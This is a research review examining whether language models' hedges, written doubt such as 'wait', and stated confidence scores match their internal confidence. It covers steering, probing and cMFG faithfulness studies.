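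Later steps had higher scores on average, which is evidence against the idea that the end of a chain does nothing. Scalena and colleagues borrowed their number-corruption test from this work, and both sets of results are ambiguous in the same way. A late step that states the final result will score highly if the model copies the altered number, whether or not the step contains any real checking. The test also works better on calculations than on a bare "Wait, let me double-check", which has no number to alter.

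Hwang and colleagues ran a blunter test, blocking each model from writing the words it used more in wrong reasoning chains. For the distilled R1, those words included "wait", "alternatively" and "but", and blocking them lowered average accuracy from 81.0% to 77.3%. For s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason on only about 1,000 examples, they also included "wait" and "alternatively", but accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%.

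Among "waits" that came before the jump in answer probability, those in the distilled R1 were about four times as likely as those in s1.1 to precede a rise of more than 80%. This suggests that "wait" is closer to imitation in s1.1 and more often accompanies useful reasoning in R1. But the researchers blocked several words throughout the chain, so the resulting loss of accuracy doesn't show that the "waits" after the answer had settled were useful.

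Prompting a model to reconsider its answer can improve accuracy even when the model's own changes of strategy don't. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined over a million reasoning chains from small Qwen2.5 and Llama models during reinforcement learning. About 6.3% contained a mid-chain change of strategy, and these changes usually accompanied lower accuracy, even when the model was uncertain. But when the researchers gave the model its first attempt back with a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points. Such prompts helped reliably when the model was uncertain, as measured by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt, regardless of the prompt's wording.

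*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that a model's internal assessment of its own reasoning has no effect on later text until the model puts it into words, which would explain why written doubt might help. That claim is too strong, since later tokens can draw on the hidden states of earlier ones. It is plausible, though, that once "wait, is that correct?" is in the text, every later layer can use it and the most likely continuation is a check. A "wait" could then be useful even if it doesn't accurately reflect the model's confidence.

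### The hidden state just before "wait"

If written doubt came from internal uncertainty, a model's hidden state before a "wait" should differ from its state before a confident conclusion. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had GPT-4o label sentences in which distilled R1 models expressed uncertainty or backtracked, then used the labels to find a direction in the hidden states for each behavior. On 50 new tasks, adding a direction increased the matching behavior in the models' writing, and subtracting it reduced that behavior.

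However, a direction derived from uncertain-sounding sentences may change how the model writes without changing its confidence in its answer. Venhoff and colleagues measured how often the behaviors occurred, but not whether the expressed doubt matched the model's confidence.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied a distilled R1 model with 8 billion weights. They broke down its hidden state at the last token before "wait" into 32,768 learned features and estimated how much each one raised or lowered the probability of "wait". They then examined the 50 features that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

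Strengthening some of the "wait" features only made the model repeat the word. Features that lowered the word's probability had more varied effects, such as making the model start again, wrap up, or write "I don't know" over and over. The state before "wait" therefore contains information about what kind of reasoning comes next. Most of this evidence comes from steering the continuation of a single prompt, about three primes that add up to 100. The researchers also did not compare the features with the model's confidence in an answer.

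Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, made that comparison in three models with 32 billion weights. They identified every sentence in which a model arrived at an answer and could plausibly have stopped. In 84% to 89% of reasoning chains, the model proposed only one answer, yet it proposed that answer five to nine times on average. A word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" followed at least half of the earlier proposals and only about 2% of the final ones. This difference is largely due to how a final proposal is defined, since the model must stop soon after it.

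At each proposal, the researchers asked for the model's confidence from 0 to 9. They took the difference between the average hidden states for high and low ratings as a confidence direction. Adding it right after a proposal lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 0.22 to 0.34, and subtracting it raised the probability by 0.36 to 0.42. When they started adding the direction at a proposal before the last one and kept adding it, the model made about four fewer further proposals, with little loss of accuracy.

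The opposite transfer failed. A direction that separated final proposals from earlier ones changed how often the model backtracked but had little effect on its stated confidence. This asymmetry suggests that the confidence direction does more than control whether the model writes "wait".

The relationship also appeared without steering, which matters more for the fourth premise. The further a model's hidden state lay along the confidence direction, the lower the probability of a backtracking word, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.68. Written doubt at these points therefore tracks something related to confidence, though far from perfectly. A model's confidence can also rise while its answer stays the same. If a model proposes 107 at a confidence of 0.6, writes "wait", checks the answer, and proposes 107 again at 0.9, that first doubt was reasonable.

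Cheng and colleagues note that steering shows what the direction can do, not how much the models rely on it in ordinary use. They derived the direction from the models' stated confidence, which may be inaccurate. Models also sometimes stop without becoming confident. Some chains ended with a remark that the model had spent a long time on the problem and would go with its current answer, so the absence of another "wait" was not a sign of confidence either.

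## Hedging words compared with internal confidence

The fourth premise, that written doubt doesn't track internal confidence, is hard to test by counting how often a model writes "wait", because a sentence either contains the word or doesn't, while confidence comes in degrees. Wording can also show degrees of confidence, as "almost certainly", "probably" and "possibly" do. Researchers can therefore score how confident a sentence sounds and measure the gap between that score and the model's internal confidence.

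### Two standards for an honest hedge

Suppose a model answers questions about the birthplaces of minor novelists. It gives the same answer each time when asked any one question 20 times, but across all the questions, only 60% of its answers are correct. How firmly should it word them?

Suppose a model gives the same answer each time it is asked a given question, but only 60% of its answers across questions are correct. Its internal confidence, measured by repeated sampling, is 1.0, so faithful calibration requires firm wording. Calibration to accuracy requires a hedge that conveys about 60% confidence, because a reader who trusted firm wording would be wrong four times out of ten. No wording meets both standards. The 60% hedge would also be the same on every answer, so it wouldn't help a reader tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

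Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for the faithful standard. Under it, "I am confident" would mean the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" would mean it might well contradict itself. They call firm but wrong answers like those about the novelists "honest mistakes", which a model can avoid only by learning more facts. They also consider faithful wording more achievable than separating true answers from false ones, because it requires only information the model already has. But users mostly want to know whether the answer is right, and a perfectly faithful model could still mislead them by expressing confidence in a wrong one.

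Faithful calibration is the relevant standard for performed hesitancy. If the model with 20 matching answers writes "perhaps", the word does not reflect internal doubt, even though the caution would help the reader on four questions out of ten.

### Scoring a single claim

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to a claim based only on the response. In survey data, the median reader takes "almost certain" to mean 95%, "likely" and "probably" 70%, "about even" 50% and "improbable" 10%. The middle half of readers put "we believe" anywhere from 65% to 85%. In practice, a second language model scores the text for decisiveness after seeing examples of such ratings.

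Yona and colleagues estimate internal confidence by repeated sampling, as the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict the original one. The faithfulness of a claim is then

$$F = 1 - |\,\text{decisiveness} - \text{internal confidence}\,|$$

In the quiz about the shortest day, suppose the model writes that the odds are better than even that the answer is Jupiter. Readers take this to mean about 60%, but 19 of the model's 20 samples agree on Jupiter, so the hedge is needless and its faithfulness is 1 − |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.65. If the model instead writes "The answer is Jupiter", with a decisiveness of 1.0, but only 10 of the 20 samples agree, the claim is overconfident and its faithfulness is 1 − |1.0 − 0.5| = 0.50.

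### What the cMFG score measures

A plain average of these scores would flatter models that are usually sure. If a model answers everything firmly and has an average confidence of 0.9, its average faithfulness is also 0.9, although it never adjusts its wording. Yona and colleagues therefore use the *conditional mean faithful generation* score, or cMFG. They sort answers into ten bins by internal confidence, from 0 to 1, and give each bin the same weight:

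$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10}\bar{F}_b$$

where $\bar{F}_b$ is the average faithfulness in bin $b$. For a model that is always firm, the faithfulness of each answer equals its internal confidence, and the average over evenly spread confidences is 0.5. This is why researchers treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence.

However, wording can be unrelated to confidence and still score well above 0.5. If every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, the formula gives

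$$\text{cMFG} = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

| Wording of every answer, whatever the confidence | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "Almost certain" | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "About even" | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A random level between 0 and 1 | varies | 0.67 |

A model could thus raise its score from 0.50 to 0.71 by adding "probably" to everything it writes. The score is useful for identifying models that never hedge, but a score of 0.7 doesn't show that a model hedges in the right places. A correlation between decisiveness and confidence is better evidence that it does.

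The score also doesn't show the direction of the error. It penalizes a decisiveness of 0.60 with a confidence of 0.95 as much as a decisiveness of 0.95 with a confidence of 0.60, although only the first could be performed hesitancy. To find out which error is more common, one has to look at decisiveness and confidence separately.

### Answers that sound surer than the model

Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's first Gemini model, all long superseded, on factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored only 0.52 to 0.57 on how well their hedging matched their confidence, because they never hedged. Yet on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and works, no model's average confidence was above about 0.8. Other prompts, most of which asked the models to hedge when unsure, gave scores from 0.51 to 0.70.

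The best score came from Gemini Ultra on PopQA, when it was told to hedge uncertain answers. When the researchers added worked examples to the same instruction, its score fell back to 0.53, while GPT-4's rose from 0.58 to 0.63. In two of the best-scoring combinations, decisiveness still correlated only weakly with confidence. The models had begun to hedge, but their hedges often didn't match their confidence. The researchers also excluded questions that a model declined to answer, up to 10% on average for some prompts, so models got no credit for saying they didn't know.

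*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions, including mathematics, science and common sense. When the models were not asked to hedge, average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and the models often sounded almost certain even when they were very unsure. With the best of four simple hedging prompts chosen for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The wording of the prompt made little difference. Across prompts and question sets, average decisiveness rose significantly with average confidence in only two of the 16 models.

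Some of the lowest scores are probably artifacts. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on one set of yes-or-no questions. That score is impossible if every answer makes one claim and the answers fill all ten bins, because an answer with a confidence near 0.5 can't have a faithfulness much below 0.5. Empty bins can therefore lower a score, so an average below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a model's wording is worse than uniformly firm wording.

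Liu and colleagues raised models' scores by telling them that they were highly aware of their own uncertainty and giving them examples of hedges. On PopQA, these "metacognitive" prompts raised GPT-4o mini from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B from 0.53 to as much as 0.74. Both models reached 0.69 without the claim about self-awareness, so the examples of hedges accounted for most of the gain. People preferred the answers from the full prompts to those from a simple hedging prompt, with a win rate of 83%. But a model that described every answer as about equally likely to be right or wrong would also score 0.75, so the result doesn't establish that the models learned when to hedge.

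The same study tested whether methods that improve ordinary calibration also make wording more faithful. Two recent methods reduced cMFG from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29, though empty bins may again partly explain such low scores. Temperature scaling, an older method that rescales a model's probabilities to fit known outcomes, raised the score in 8 of 16 combinations of model and question set and lowered it in 5. So improving calibration sometimes makes wording more faithful, but not reliably.

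### Whether a model has its own meaning for "likely"

All these scores are based on the assumption that a hedge means what a human reader takes it to mean. A model might instead use hedges differently but consistently, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9. Its hedges would sound wrong to people, but they would still track its confidence, and a reader could learn to interpret them.

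*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. The researchers told the models to hedge, collected every sentence that contained a given hedge, and averaged the model's internal confidence in those sentences. The results for Qwen3-32B show how much the meaning of a hedge depends on the task:

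| Hedge | PopQA (obscure facts) | HaluEval (spotting made-up answers) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

In each column, words that express more certainty go with equal or higher confidence, so the model's choice of hedge isn't arbitrary. But "possibly" in a science answer goes with more confidence than "probably" in an answer about an obscure film, so a reader would have to interpret the hedges differently for each subject.

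Other results suggest that much of the information about a model's confidence lies in whether it hedges at all. When the researchers ranked GPT-5's hedges by confidence and counted "no hedge" as one of them, the rankings from different question sets had an average correlation of 0.83. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell to 0.33. The drop was even larger for Qwen3-32B, from 0.88 to 0.27, though two of the 13 models showed no drop. Unhedged sentences did not always have higher confidence than hedged ones. On science questions, GPT-5's unhedged sentences averaged 0.74, compared with 0.81 for sentences containing "most likely".

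The study also casts doubt on the gains from metacognitive prompts. In all four models tested with such a prompt, average internal confidence varied less from one hedge to another, relative to the mean. In Llama 3.1 8B, this relative spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. The choice of hedge therefore became less informative about internal confidence, even though a prompt of this kind had raised faithfulness scores in 2025. Both results make sense if the prompt mainly led models to hedge more.

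Some of the examples are clearly needless hedges. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, with an internal confidence of 1.00. GPT-5 answered another question with "It was likely Brent", also at 1.00. However, the instructions asked for a "hedged answer" and nothing else, so the models may have hedged only because they were told to. The examples are good evidence that a model can hedge without internal doubt, but they don't reliably show how often it does so unprompted.

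### Three measures of confidence in reasoning text

Unprompted doubt is much more common inside the chain of thought. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied the faithfulness score to reasoning text by splitting each chain into steps at its blank lines. A language model scored the decisiveness of every step, and the researchers estimated the reasoning model's confidence in three ways:

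- **Recurrent confidence** starts from the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. It uses hidden states to find links between each step and the one before, then blends the result with the running value: $p_i = 0.4\,q_i + 0.6\,p_{i-1}$, where $q_i$ is the confidence of the current step alone.
- **DeepConf** measures how far one candidate for the next token stands out from the others. It averages $-\log P$ over the five most likely tokens, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1.
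- **Sampling consistency** restarts the model ten times from the text before a step. The score is the share of continuations that agree with the original step.

The baseline results for two models, averaged over five sets of questions in mathematics, science, law, story comprehension and general expert knowledge, were:

| Model | Decisiveness | Recurrent confidence | DeepConf | Sampling consistency |
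|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.628 | 0.813 | 0.694 | 0.760 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.766 | 0.682 |

QwQ's text sounded less confident than the model's internal confidence by all three measures of that confidence. The pattern was consistent across subjects, with decisiveness below confidence in 14 of the 15 comparisons that make up these averages. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a smaller model trained on R1's reasoning, showed no clear gap, since its decisiveness fell between its highest and lowest confidence averages.

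On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, QwQ's reasoning had a decisiveness of 0.545, while its confidence averaged between 0.607 and 0.820. The text was therefore too hesitant by the standard of faithful calibration. But only 11% of the model's answers were correct, so the same text was far too sure by the standard of ordinary calibration.

The gaps need careful interpretation because the scales aren't strictly comparable. If a model gives its top token a probability of 96% and the next four 1% each, DeepConf returns only 0.46. No distribution can score below 0.20, even one in which the five tokens are equally likely. The researchers chose the divisor of 8 based on the range of values they saw in early experiments. A divisor of 10 would have lowered QwQ's DeepConf average to about 0.56, below its decisiveness, reversing the gap.

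The decisiveness scale has a similar problem with text that makes no claim. The scoring instructions give a rating of 0.011 to an example question about whether someone would change their view. A step such as "What if I try the third option?" may therefore count as extremely hesitant, although it is weak evidence of how sure the writer is. The scores also correlate less strongly with human ratings on longer texts (0.63) than on short hedged answers (0.88). Averaging over a thousand chains largely cancels random errors, but it would not remove a tendency to treat every check as doubt.

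Confidence in a step also differs from confidence in the answer. All three estimates concern the text of the current step, and two of them depend mainly on how predictable its tokens are. If a model nearly always writes "Wait, let me double-check" at a certain point, that step will look confident whether or not the model has settled on Jupiter. A mismatch therefore shows that the hesitant text was predictable or easy to reproduce, but performed hesitancy also requires high confidence in an answer.

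Rank correlations avoid the problem of scale because they depend only on whether firmer text goes with higher confidence. Gani and colleagues report that the decisiveness of whole chains has an average correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with sampling consistency. For single steps, the correlations are 0.45 with DeepConf, 0.21 with recurrent confidence and 0.16 with sampling consistency. The fourth premise therefore looks doubtful when confidence is measured by DeepConf, but almost correct when it is measured by sampling consistency. DeepConf may correlate more strongly because it is computed from the tokens of the same text that the researchers scored for decisiveness.

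The measures can also disagree about a single chain. QwQ answered one legal question correctly with reasoning that included "But I'm uncertain" and had an average decisiveness of 0.565. Its confidence was 0.676 by DeepConf, 0.726 by recurrent confidence and 0.880 by sampling consistency, so the same text looks fairly faithful or much too hesitant depending on the measure. Sampling consistency can also be misleading, as it was 1.000, the maximum, for a three-step chain in which QwQ misunderstood a story and answered wrongly.

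If a model settled on its answer early but kept writing doubts, we might expect the gap between its wording and its confidence to widen along the chain of thought. The gap widened slightly in DeepSeek-R1-8B, but QwQ's wording became more faithful to its confidence towards the end. This is some evidence against performed hesitancy as the explanation for QwQ's gap, though these estimates might not show when an answer settles.

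The faithfulness gains from the metacognitive prompts did not carry over to reasoning models. Gani and colleagues told the models that they were precisely aware of their uncertainty and gave them 17 hedges with a probability for each. On problems from past AIME competitions, the prompts raised DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy from 62.8% to 77.2% but changed its three faithfulness scores by less than 0.01. Averaged over models and subjects, the effect on faithfulness was close to zero.

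Those scores use a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows, which avoids empty bins. The 0.5 baseline doesn't apply to this variant. If a model's confidence always lay between 0.6 and 1.0, a constant decisiveness of 0.8 could score as high as 0.90. The reported values of roughly 0.65 to 0.79 therefore don't by themselves show that wording tracks confidence.

### Which error is more common

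In ordinary answers, the models of 2024 and 2025 mostly erred by sounding too sure. When decisiveness is close to 1.0, a model can hardly sound less confident than it is internally. Later models may behave differently. The 2026 study of GPT-5 and its contemporaries can't rule this out, because it measured only answers in which the researchers had asked for hedges.

In reasoning text, needless hedging is more common by all three measures, though only barely by sampling consistency. Gani and colleagues counted the direction of the mismatch across all their examples:

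| Confidence measure | Text less sure than the model | Text surer than the model | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent confidence | 65.4% | 26.9% | 7.7% |
| DeepConf | 54.1% | 31.2% | 14.7% |
| Sampling consistency | 46.4% | 44.7% | 8.9% |

These shares inherit the uncertainty about scale. A comparison of models before and after reasoning training is more convincing, because a change in the gap means something even if its absolute size doesn't. Gani and colleagues took two ordinary chat models and versions of them that other researchers had trained on reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-R1:

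| Model and questions | Decisiveness | Recurrent confidence | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 |

On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, decisiveness fell by more than a third in both models, while neither measure of confidence moved by more than 0.09. The trained models wrote seven to eleven times as much, and questioned and corrected themselves more. This is the study's strongest evidence that a model can start to write more hesitantly without becoming less confident, but it isn't conclusive because training also changed what the models wrote about. A chain with more questions and checks would get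 a lower decisiveness score even if its claims were as firm as before.

Training on another model's reasoning doesn't always make the text too hesitant, either. Qwen3-8B, which already reasoned at length, used much more hesitant wording than its very high DeepConf scores would suggest. DeepSeek-R1-8B comes from the same base model but was trained on R1's reasoning chains. Its wording was firmer and its confidence lower, so the gap between them was much smaller. The size of the mismatch therefore depends on the particular training and can differ widely between models with the same base.

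Yona and colleagues (2026) treat unwarranted certainty as the usual failure, and they cite work that found reasoning models better than others at expressing their confidence. That finding may not conflict with these results, because a model can give a reasonable estimate of its confidence once it has finished, even if its earlier steps sounded more doubtful than it was.

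## Stated confidence scores and the signals inside the model

Asking a model for a number is the most direct way to try to learn how sure it is. Suppose the model in the planet quiz answers "Jupiter", a user asks how confident it is from 0 to 100, and it writes "95". That number might reflect the strength of the signal that produced "Jupiter", a separate evaluation of the finished answer, or just the sort of number people usually give, whatever the answer.

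Early results favored the view that models imitate how people state their confidence. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%, much as people do. Round numbers can still carry information, though, since a person who is about 83% sure says 80 or 85. A better test is whether the stated number rises and falls with other measures of confidence.

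### Thirty models, question by question

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, ran this test on 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, such as judging grammar, spotting paraphrases and answering MMLU questions, the models chose an option and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with the probability the model assigned to the chosen option's token.

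The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the ratings. Averaging the questions within each combination of model, task and prompt first raises the correlation to 0.48, but that figure is misleading because it mixes base models, which only continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. The instruction-tuned models tend to score higher on both measures, which creates a trend across the two groups. The correlation is 0.26 within the base models and about zero within the instruction-tuned models.

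A model can report its confidence accurately and still show a low correlation. If its token probability is 0.99 on nearly every question, an accurate report would be 10 nearly every time, and the little variation left would be mostly noise. Many of the larger instruction-tuned models had token probabilities close to 1. Many of the smaller base models instead had little variation in their ratings, which were almost all 8 or 10. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel", in which many different internal states produce the same number. Models that used more of the scale tended to have higher correlations, but their ratings were also further from their token probabilities on average.

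Instruction tuning raised the average correlation from 0.118 to 0.172, a difference just short of statistical significance. It also widened the average distance between rating and token probability from 0.241 to 0.271, and raised the calibration error of the ratings from 0.191 to 0.287. So the tuned models may have been slightly better at giving higher ratings to the answers they favored more strongly, but their ratings were less accurate as probabilities of being right.

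Small changes to the prompt also shifted the ratings. On three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the researchers added praise ("Your last answer was perfect"), criticism or an irrelevant remark, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. In a separate test, they told the model to make its rating reflect its own token probabilities:

| Addition to the prompt | Average rating | Correlation with token probability |
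|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to report token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark raised the ratings and weakened their link to token probability. Even criticism raised the ratings, which suggests that the models were not simply responding to approval. The instruction to report token probabilities made no significant difference, so a model can't necessarily report an internal quantity just because the prompt names it.

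The link was stronger for some open questions. For open questions, the researchers used semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers share one meaning and high when their meanings vary. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the correlations between instruction-tuned models' ratings and low semantic entropy ranged from 0.15 to 0.59. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, they ranged from −0.02 to 0.25.

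Even imprecise confidence ratings can be useful. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each classification question 16 times, a plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting the votes by the model's ratings raised this to 78.3%, although the prompts also differed, since only the prompt for the weighted vote asked for a rating.

### Which signal is best calibrated

Terranova and colleagues compared the calibration of four confidence signals in 23 model variants with 1 to 32 billion weights, using the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probability was the best calibrated overall, followed by repeated sampling, hedges converted to probabilities, and finally stated numbers. All four methods did best in English, although its lead over French in calibration error was not significant.

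Some of the verbal reports expressed less than 25% confidence, which makes little sense when a model has chosen the most likely of four options. Even if it found all four equally likely, its choice would have a 25% chance of being right. The verbal reports therefore erred in both directions, although people usually criticize stated confidence for being too high.

Token probability loses its advantage when the model answers in its own words instead of choosing an option letter. In a smaller test of such answers, its calibration error was 0.537, compared with 0.490 for hedges, and both are poor. The probability of a free answer depends partly on how predictable its wording is, so "Jupiter" and "It's Jupiter" can have different probabilities even though they are the same answer. The ranking from multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't show that token probability is the model's "real" confidence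 in general.

Terranova and colleagues also found that instruction tuning improved the calibration of hedges and stated numbers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it made ratings worse. The prompts may explain part of this difference. Zhang and colleagues showed their base models two worked examples with middling ratings such as 5 and 6, which may have discouraged extreme ones. Terranova and colleagues attribute the improvement they saw to the tuned models being better at following instructions and producing the required format. The apparent effect of training on confidence may therefore depend on how well the base model handles the question.

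### Two probes and the angle between them

A mismatch between stated confidence and token probability doesn't show whether the model lacks a good estimate or has one that it fails to report. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for such an estimate in the hidden states. They argue that stated confidence goes wrong because of "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

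A model solved each problem 50 times, and the share of correct solutions served as its expected accuracy on that problem. A linear probe was trained to predict this share from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In a separate run, the model rated its confidence that it could solve the problem from 0 to 100, without solving it. A second probe was trained to predict that rating. On new problems, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

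Each probe has a list of weights, $w_{\text{acc}}$ or $w_{\text{conf}}$, which one can picture as a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine measures how closely the two directions agree:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_{\text{acc}} \cdot w_{\text{conf}}}{\lVert w_{\text{acc}}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{conf}}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the directions were almost perpendicular. Two random directions would usually be about as close to perpendicular, because hidden states consist of thousands of numbers.

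When the cosine between two probes' directions is zero, moving the hidden state along one direction doesn't change the other probe's reading, but the two readings can still be correlated across questions. Suppose one number in the hidden state holds the model's expected accuracy, another holds the confidence it will state, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The first probe would put all its weight on the first number and the second probe on the second, so the cosine would be 0, but the readings would still have a correlation of 0.9.

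Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests with ten directions for each quantity instead of one. Removing all ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer, and removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99%. The strongest correlation they could find between a combination of confidence directions and a combination of accuracy directions was 0.40. These results are much better evidence than the cosine that the two signals are separate, but they also show that the signals are not wholly independent.

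The comparison of +0.26 with −0.63 uses a different kind of direction. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average hidden state for low stated confidence from the average for high stated confidence, and did the same for accuracy. Unlike probe weights, these differences reflect correlations between stated confidence and accuracy. In the example with two numbers, the questions with high expected accuracy would also have high stated confidence, so the cosine would be about 0.99 instead of 0. The +0.26 and −0.63 are therefore not comparable with the 0.04.

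When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between these directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21, a weak agreement. When the model was asked to solve the problem as well, the cosine was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. The hidden states behind high ratings thus tended to lie in roughly the opposite direction from those on problems the model usually solved. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes signs of effort for signs of confidence.

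However, the joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the researchers recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could have contaminated the rating. At most, the instruction to solve the problem changed how the model prepared to rate itself. In a reasoning model that rates its answer last, reasoning may even improve the rating. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) found that a distilled R1 with 32 billion parameters was regularly overconfident when it rated an answer without much reasoning. Forcing it to write a long chain of thought before the answer made its ratings much more informative.

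Miao and Ungar tested only models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and their detailed measurements of the angles come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Larger models may connect the two signals better. They also trained the accuracy probe on 50 graded attempts at each problem, and it may have learned to recognize the kinds of problem that this model tends to get wrong. A hidden state that represents "a difficult integral" would help the probe even if the model never used that information to estimate its chance of answering correctly.

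### One direction for uncertain wording

The researchers separated expected accuracy from the stated confidence score. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for uncertain wording, which includes hedges and replies such as "I don't know". They used a language model to score how uncertain each answer sounded. They then selected the questions with the most and the least uncertain answers and took the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at the last token of the question.

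Adding the resulting direction to the hidden states of three small models made their answers sound more uncertain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction from TriviaQA had the same effect on questions from NQ-Open and PopQA, so it is not specific to one set of facts. The paper's claim that a single direction governs verbal uncertainty is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, because other directions might also change the wording.

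To see whether the wording matched the models' internal uncertainty, Ji and colleagues computed the semantic entropy of several sampled answers to each question:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of meaning $c$. If all the samples say Jupiter, the entropy is 0. If 60% say Jupiter and 40% say Saturn, it is 0.67. Before any steering, the correlations between this quantity and verbal uncertainty were:

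| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | Refusals on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 14% |

The low correlations on PopQA are partly an artifact of refusals. A model that replies "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain, but all its replies have the same meaning, so its semantic entropy is close to 0. Ji and colleagues regard such replies as appropriate behavior, not a real mismatch. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral 7B and the large Llama refused about equally often but had correlations of 0.15 and 0.59.

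The larger Llama also had the higher correlation on every set of questions, with an average of 0.60 compared with 0.34 for the smaller one. This is only one pair of models, but it is a reason not to assume that the link is as weak in large models as in small ones. Ji and colleagues wanted to correct the reverse of performed hesitancy, since the models often gave firm answers when their samples disagreed. Hedged answers that were not refusals were rare, so the correlations mostly compare firm answers with "I don't know" and are weaker evidence about the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

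### When the model computes its rating

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence rating only when it has to state it. They showed Gemma 3 27B a question and the short answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and "Confidence:". The hidden state at the line break can't depend on the instructions, because tokens draw only on earlier ones. If that state influences the rating, the model must have evaluated its answer before reaching the request.

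The researchers changed the hidden states at different tokens and measured how the confidence rating changed. Adding a high-confidence direction at the line break raised the rating, and adding a low-confidence direction lowered it. The effect was largest at layers 21 to 25. The same method worked best at layers 30 to 35 when applied at the final colon, and had no effect at the token directly after the line break. The earlier peak at the line break suggests that the model stores an evaluation there and retrieves it at the colon.

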